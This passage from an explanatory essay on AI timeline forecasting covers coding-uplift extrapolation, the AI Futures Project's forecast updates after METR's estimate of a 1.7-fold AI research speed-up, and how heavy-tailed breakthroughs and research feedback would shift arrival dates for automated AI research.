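3. It multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, the amount that would give the same capability with today's algorithms.
4. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.
5. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and at "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Both raise the research effort in step 2.

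Step 4 originally relied on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

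The full model runs many simulations with different parameters. As described, each run follows a smooth path once its parameters are set, with no random breakthroughs. The results can still vary widely. Lifland's overall August forecast for the Automated Coder, which also reflects judgement from outside the model, gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% only by October 2070. As in Epoch AI's 2022 comparison, a very long tail of late dates can come entirely from uncertainty about the process.

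### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the forecast dates moved much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report was the largest single reason. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

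All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish, giving even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Several simple extrapolations gave similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
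| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these forecasts start from Anthropic's recent record, so they don't independently confirm one another. If that record included a temporary boost, those forecasts would all be too early.

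The last row comes from keeping only the simulations that match the new estimate. Lifland and colleagues found that the date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the runs that match the November figure alone. Filtering can select only among explanations that the model contains. No run includes a lucky breakthrough, so in every surviving run the speed-up comes from the parameters, which then keep progress fast. If random jumps had been just as likely to produce the same speed-up, half of the surviving runs would have reached it by luck, and progress in those runs would return to a slower pace.

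### What heavy tails would add

The 21 months in Kokotajlo's simple forecast are close to the 20 steps of the running example, except that the unit is a month of progress instead of a year. The earlier results therefore apply here if breakthroughs arrive about once a month.

| Version of the 20-month forecast | Median arrival (months) |
|---|---|
| 20 equal steps | 20 |
| Pareto sizes, α = 1.5 | 24 |
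| Pareto waits, α = 1.5, starting just after a breakthrough | 16 |
| Equal steps, 30% chance that a missing insight is also needed | 22 |
| Equal steps, pace doubles every 12 months | 13 |
| Equal steps, pace doubles every 6 months | 10 |

Heavy-tailed jump sizes again make very early arrival more likely, but they shift the median by four months, no more than uncertainty about ordinary parameters could. Kokotajlo's date would be six months earlier if coding uplift doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, instead of every five. It would be about three and a half months later if an Automated Coder required an uplift of 32, the full model's median.

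The heavy tail from the missing insight has the larger effect on the forecast. In that row, the wait for the insight has a Lindy form with α = 1, and researchers have already spent ten years looking for it. The median moves by only two months, but the time by which arrival is 90% likely goes from 26 months to 20 years. A forecaster who doubts that current methods are enough should therefore change the forecast's late tail far more than its median.

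A similar calculation can estimate how long the trend itself will last, and the AI Futures Project uses the Lindy effect as a rule of thumb for this. If the faster trend began in April 2024, the α = 1 formula gives it about a 60% chance of lasting another 20 months. Progress could either speed up or slow down when the trend breaks.

### Why feedback may matter more

Feedback from AI to research affects every run, whereas giant breakthroughs affect only a few. In the table, a pace that doubles every year brings the median forward by about seven months. The effect is even larger after research is fully automated, when it depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. If each takes 0.7 times as long, ten doublings take only 3.2 times as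 long as the first.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's median estimate of q was 1.2 when improved research taste was the only source of progress. But q was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. A moderate error in this one parameter can therefore change the length of a takeoff eightfold, even without random breakthroughs.

Feedback also makes it harder to tell a jump from a change of rate. If better AI speeds up research, a one-off jump in capability is followed by a steeper trend even when nothing else has changed. The jump still saves only the time the skipped steps would have taken. Suppose each unit of progress raises the pace by about 5%. The 20-month forecast then shrinks to 12.6 months, and an immediate jump of 5 units saves 4.4 months, compared with 5 months without feedback.

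*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three links: more capable AI does more research work, more research work raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first link is much stronger than expected and the third somewhat stronger. The second is the least certain. A twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views, but such a shortage could still appear later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI research will be automated early, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

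Judgement could be another bottleneck. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics, but checking whether a research direction is good is slow and difficult. If choosing good directions requires a separate advance, faster coding will help researchers look for it, but the arrival date will depend on how long that one advance takes.
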